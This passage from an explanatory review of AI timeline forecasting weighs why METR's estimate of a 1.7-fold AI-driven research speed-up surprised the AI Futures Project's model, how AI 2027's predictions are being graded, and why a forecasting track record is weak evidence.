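Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's assessment that AI is speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up at least that large in November. They looked for an explanation, but the results were inconclusive.

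One possible explanation is that Kokotajlo's August estimate of how much AI was already helping was too low. He assumed an uplift of 2, with the extra speed doubling every five months, which would give an uplift of about 2.5 by November. METR's result implies a far higher figure. Under Cotra's assumptions from the discussion of Anthropic, a 1.7-fold gain in overall progress requires software to improve 2.4 times as fast, which takes 2.4² ≈ 5.8 times as much research labour. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold uplift in the spring, but Kokotajlo had discounted it because self-reports tend to be too high.

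Halstead had mentioned two other possible problems in August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The group hadn't updated some of the model's input data since December, although he now expected companies to spend more on AI. The model also didn't fully account for rumours that developers could still make easy gains from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model.

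The surprise also casts doubt on the December remodelling, because METR's result suggests that AI gives a larger boost before coding is fully automated than the remodelling assumed. The result doesn't show that the earlier model was right, since that model had a larger boost partly because of a bug. At the time of the remodelling, one of the modellers told a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog that he was eager for real-world data on this boost to compare with the model.

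The model may instead have been right, and the inferred speed-up too high. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a survey in which OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep its latest AI rather than return to GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply researchers working about 1.3 times as fast, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. He thinks the true effect is only a little larger, and expects that extra experiment compute explains about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI does.

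A November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, offers another explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were still too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same one-time benefit from reasoning training a year later. If so, the low probability the model gave to an AI-driven speed-up could have been about right.

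### Is reality behind AI 2027 or ahead of it?

*AI 2027* made many specific predictions, so readers can check how quickly events are following its scenario. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario runs for 33 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At 65% of the pace, the same events would take 33/0.65 ≈ 51 months and end in mid-2029.

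The grade depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging by category gives 58 to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. By August, the group's estimate had risen to between 70 and 90%.

Individual predictions did much better or worse than the average:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
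- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph they had published with it.

Second Thoughts objected that the 65% grade came mainly from benchmarks and data-centre construction, while AI's measured contribution to research was only 17% of the predicted level. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that the AI-driven speed-up in research was five months ahead of the scenario. The score for what may be the scenario's most important prediction thus rose sharply, largely because of better access to one company's data.

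Naam looks at the length of tasks that AI agents complete inside companies and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. At 80% reliability, the time horizon in *AI 2027* is 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's. Like Naam's other ratios, these need correcting because METR measures how long tasks take newcomers, who work more slowly. The correction lowers the 111 to between 6 and 22. *AI 2027* could still be far too optimistic about reliability while being slightly too cautious about the pace of research.

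### Why the record is weak evidence

Most of these forecasts concern an event that hasn't happened, and a single outcome will be only weak evidence of who forecast well. For example, Greenblatt has given two probabilities for full automation by the start of 2029, 25% and 15%. If it happens by then, the higher forecast will have given the outcome 1.7 times as much probability as the lower one. If it doesn't, the lower forecast will have given the outcome 1.13 times as much (85% against 75%). It would take many such forecasts to show which forecaster had better judgment, and there are only a few.

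The forecasts that can be checked so far are also closely related. METR's time horizons, benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue all rise when models improve, so a year of unexpectedly fast progress makes every slow forecast look bad at once. Several fast years show that the slow forecasts were wrong about those years, but they are weaker evidence about which forecasting method will work if progress changes speed again.

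Revising a model makes its record harder to judge. The group's November forecast keeps only simulations that match METR's estimate, so that match can't also count as a success. The August version was tested against data the group hadn't seen, and it either failed badly or was right to give METR's result a low probability. The November version hasn't yet had a comparable test.

It's also sensitive to assumptions that no past result has checked. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether a higher test score reflects real value. If this judgment improves at the faster rate the group assumes for research taste, AI surpasses top experts at virtually all tasks in June 2027. At one sixth of that rate, AI reaches that point in February 2029.

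Finally, the group's forecasts since August have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a missed date would not show that a forecast was wrong if governments or companies had deliberately slowed development. Political events may also be hard to predict. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario correctly described chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents, but most of its predictions about politics and culture failed.
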